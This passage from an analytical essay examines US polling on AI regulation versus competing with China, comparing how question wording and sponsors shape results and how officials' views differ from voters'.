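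| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | How important is each of these aims for the government? | Extremely or very: about 80% for human control, slightly under half for competing with China |
| Change Research | 3–7 April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead? | A majority chose stricter rules |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards or no regulation? | 78% standards; 8% no regulation |

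RAND asked whether the public shares the White House's view of AI as a competition that the country must win, and answered with "a resounding yes". Its evidence supports a weaker conclusion, because someone who rates leadership at 6 out of 10 thinks it matters but has not said what they would give up for it. Support looks much lower in Pew's results, mainly because Pew reported only the top two of five answers. Adding the respondents who answered "somewhat important" brings the share who wanted the United States to lead to 77 per cent.

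When a poll asks about two goals separately, people can support both without deciding which matters more. If 72 per cent of a population wants leadership and 80 per cent wants safety rules, at least 52 per cent must want both. Wanting both can be consistent, because the goals conflict only if the rules would make the country lose its lead, and a voter may reasonably doubt that they would. Change Research surveyed 2,299 voters in March 2025 and found majorities for keeping the American lead, for slowing China's AI development, and for stricter rules at home even if those made American companies less competitive.

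Forced-choice questions show which aim people put first, but the answers depend heavily on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute found that 57 per cent of voters would ban local data centres if the alternative was to allow them with no AI rules, but only 38 per cent would if the alternative was to allow them with safety rules. Its most striking result, 78 per cent to 8 in favour of mandatory standards over no regulation, does little to test the race argument. The report describes the no-regulation option as leaving users responsible for anything illegal they do with AI, not as a way to stay ahead of China.

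The Change Research question is a better test because it mentioned that stricter rules might let China take the lead. Most people still chose the rules, and even among Republicans more wanted regulation than opposed it. But the question presented a Chinese lead only as a possibility. People who thought it unlikely could choose stricter rules without expecting to lose anything, so the result does not show how many would knowingly accept a Chinese lead.

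A Politico poll from September 2026 was less favourable to caution. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes Politico's summary that 63 per cent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down to reduce that risk if the country might fall behind, and Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritise keeping the lead. Some respondents evidently believe AI is dangerous and still accept the race argument. Slowing down may also sound like a bigger sacrifice than stricter rules. By then Trump had publicly rejected a slowdown, which may have made the question more partisan than it was in April.

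People who commission polls usually have an interest in the answers. TechNet (2025), a trade association of technology companies, reported in November that 69 per cent of voters thought a single national standard for AI was important so that start-ups could compete with bigger companies. The AI Policy Institute, whose report argues for binding oversight, found that only 16 per cent would bar states from regulating AI. These results can both hold, because half of the institute's respondents would let states act until Congress passes a law, and someone with that view may well want a national standard eventually. TechNet's statement also gave respondents a reason to agree, by presenting the standard as a help to start-ups.

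*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, is more persuasive because its result does not obviously suit the survey's sponsor. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group Eric Schmidt founded to keep the United States ahead in technology. In it, 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred speed with fewer rules. However, that question did not mention China.

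### What people think China is doing

Many Americans believe that China is ahead in AI, but few want the United States to develop it faster. In Pew's survey, 36 per cent thought China was more advanced in developing AI and only 12 per cent thought the United States was. The leading Chinese companies were actually some months behind, so people overestimated the rival, as they had during the missile gap. In the AP-NORC poll three months later, 8 per cent said AI was developing too slowly in the United States, while 64 per cent said it was developing too fast.

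But mentioning China can change people's answers. In June 2024 America's New Majority Project (2024), a polling project founded by the former Republican House speaker Newt Gingrich, first asked whether people preferred policies that limited rapid AI development or allowed it. They preferred limits by 66 per cent to 19. The project then told them that slowing down could let China and its Communist Party become the world leader, and asked, "Which is greater risk to the safety of the American people?" A plurality of 43 per cent said Chinese leadership was a greater risk than rapid American development.

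When the pollsters repeated the first question, support for developing AI as quickly as possible had risen by 14 points to 33 per cent, and support for limits had fallen to 50 per cent. America's New Majority Project concluded that the threat from China can "soften support for restrictions", but acknowledged that rapid development was still a minority position. The shift probably overstates the argument's effect in ordinary politics. People heard only one side just before they answered again, and some may have changed their answer because they thought they were expected to. A real campaign could repeat the message for months, but its opponents could reply.

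The race argument wins more public support for restrictions on China than for speed or deregulation. The AI Policy Institute found that 72 per cent of Republicans and 61 per cent of Democrats supported export controls on AI software and hardware. Voters can support those controls without giving up any safety rules at home, and most will never notice the cost.

### Whose acceptance counts

Officials and legislators, who decide whether a policy happens, have been much more receptive to the race argument than voters. Abiri quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said in 2025 that the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation", and not to burden developers with European-style rules. Trump gives competition with China as his reason for resisting a slowdown, while slightly under half of the public considers that competition highly important. His position is closer to that of his own voters than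 to that of the country as a whole. In Pew's survey, 54 per cent of Republicans called American leadership extremely or very important, against 34 per cent of Democrats. But 54 per cent of Republicans also told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast.

The race argument can succeed without persuading most voters, because opponents of a new rule only need Congress to do nothing. It has had less success with measures that legislators must vote for, such as a crash programme or a ban on state AI laws. The Senate's rejection of such a ban in 2025 is consistent with the polls, but senators may have been responding to governors and state legislators, who had their own reasons to object.

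Voters who disagree with Trump about AI also have no obvious party to vote for on the issue. Labow reports that 31 per cent of adults approved of his handling of AI. But only slightly more adults trusted the Democrats more on AI (23 per cent) than the Republicans (21 per cent), and 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a good job. Even opinions this widespread can have little effect if they don't decide how people vote, and these polls did not measure whether they do.

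Officials may also differ from the public for reasons other than lobbying. They receive secret intelligence about China and take the blame if the country falls behind. They also mostly come from groups that worry less about AI. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety to innovation less strongly than others did. Few of those people were policymakers, so the finding is only weak evidence of how policymakers think.

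*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) surveyed local officials in 2022 and 2023. Support for regulating AI rose between the surveys, though Republicans remained less supportive than Democrats. Officials also became more pessimistic about AI's effects on the economy and democracy. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 may have increased support for regulation by showing officials what AI could do, but other events in those months, including open letters and congressional hearings, could have had the same effect. Local officials are not responsible for competing with China, so they have less reason than senators to respond to warnings about AI by calling for faster development.

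To separate the effect of a frightening demonstration from the effect of talk about a race, researchers could describe the same hacking test to two groups of national officials, mention China to only one group, and compare the policies each group favours. A survey about regulation in general can't separate these effects. Without such an experiment, the White House's changes of course after Anthropic's warning about Mythos are only rough evidence of either effect, because officials were hearing about the danger and the race at the same time.
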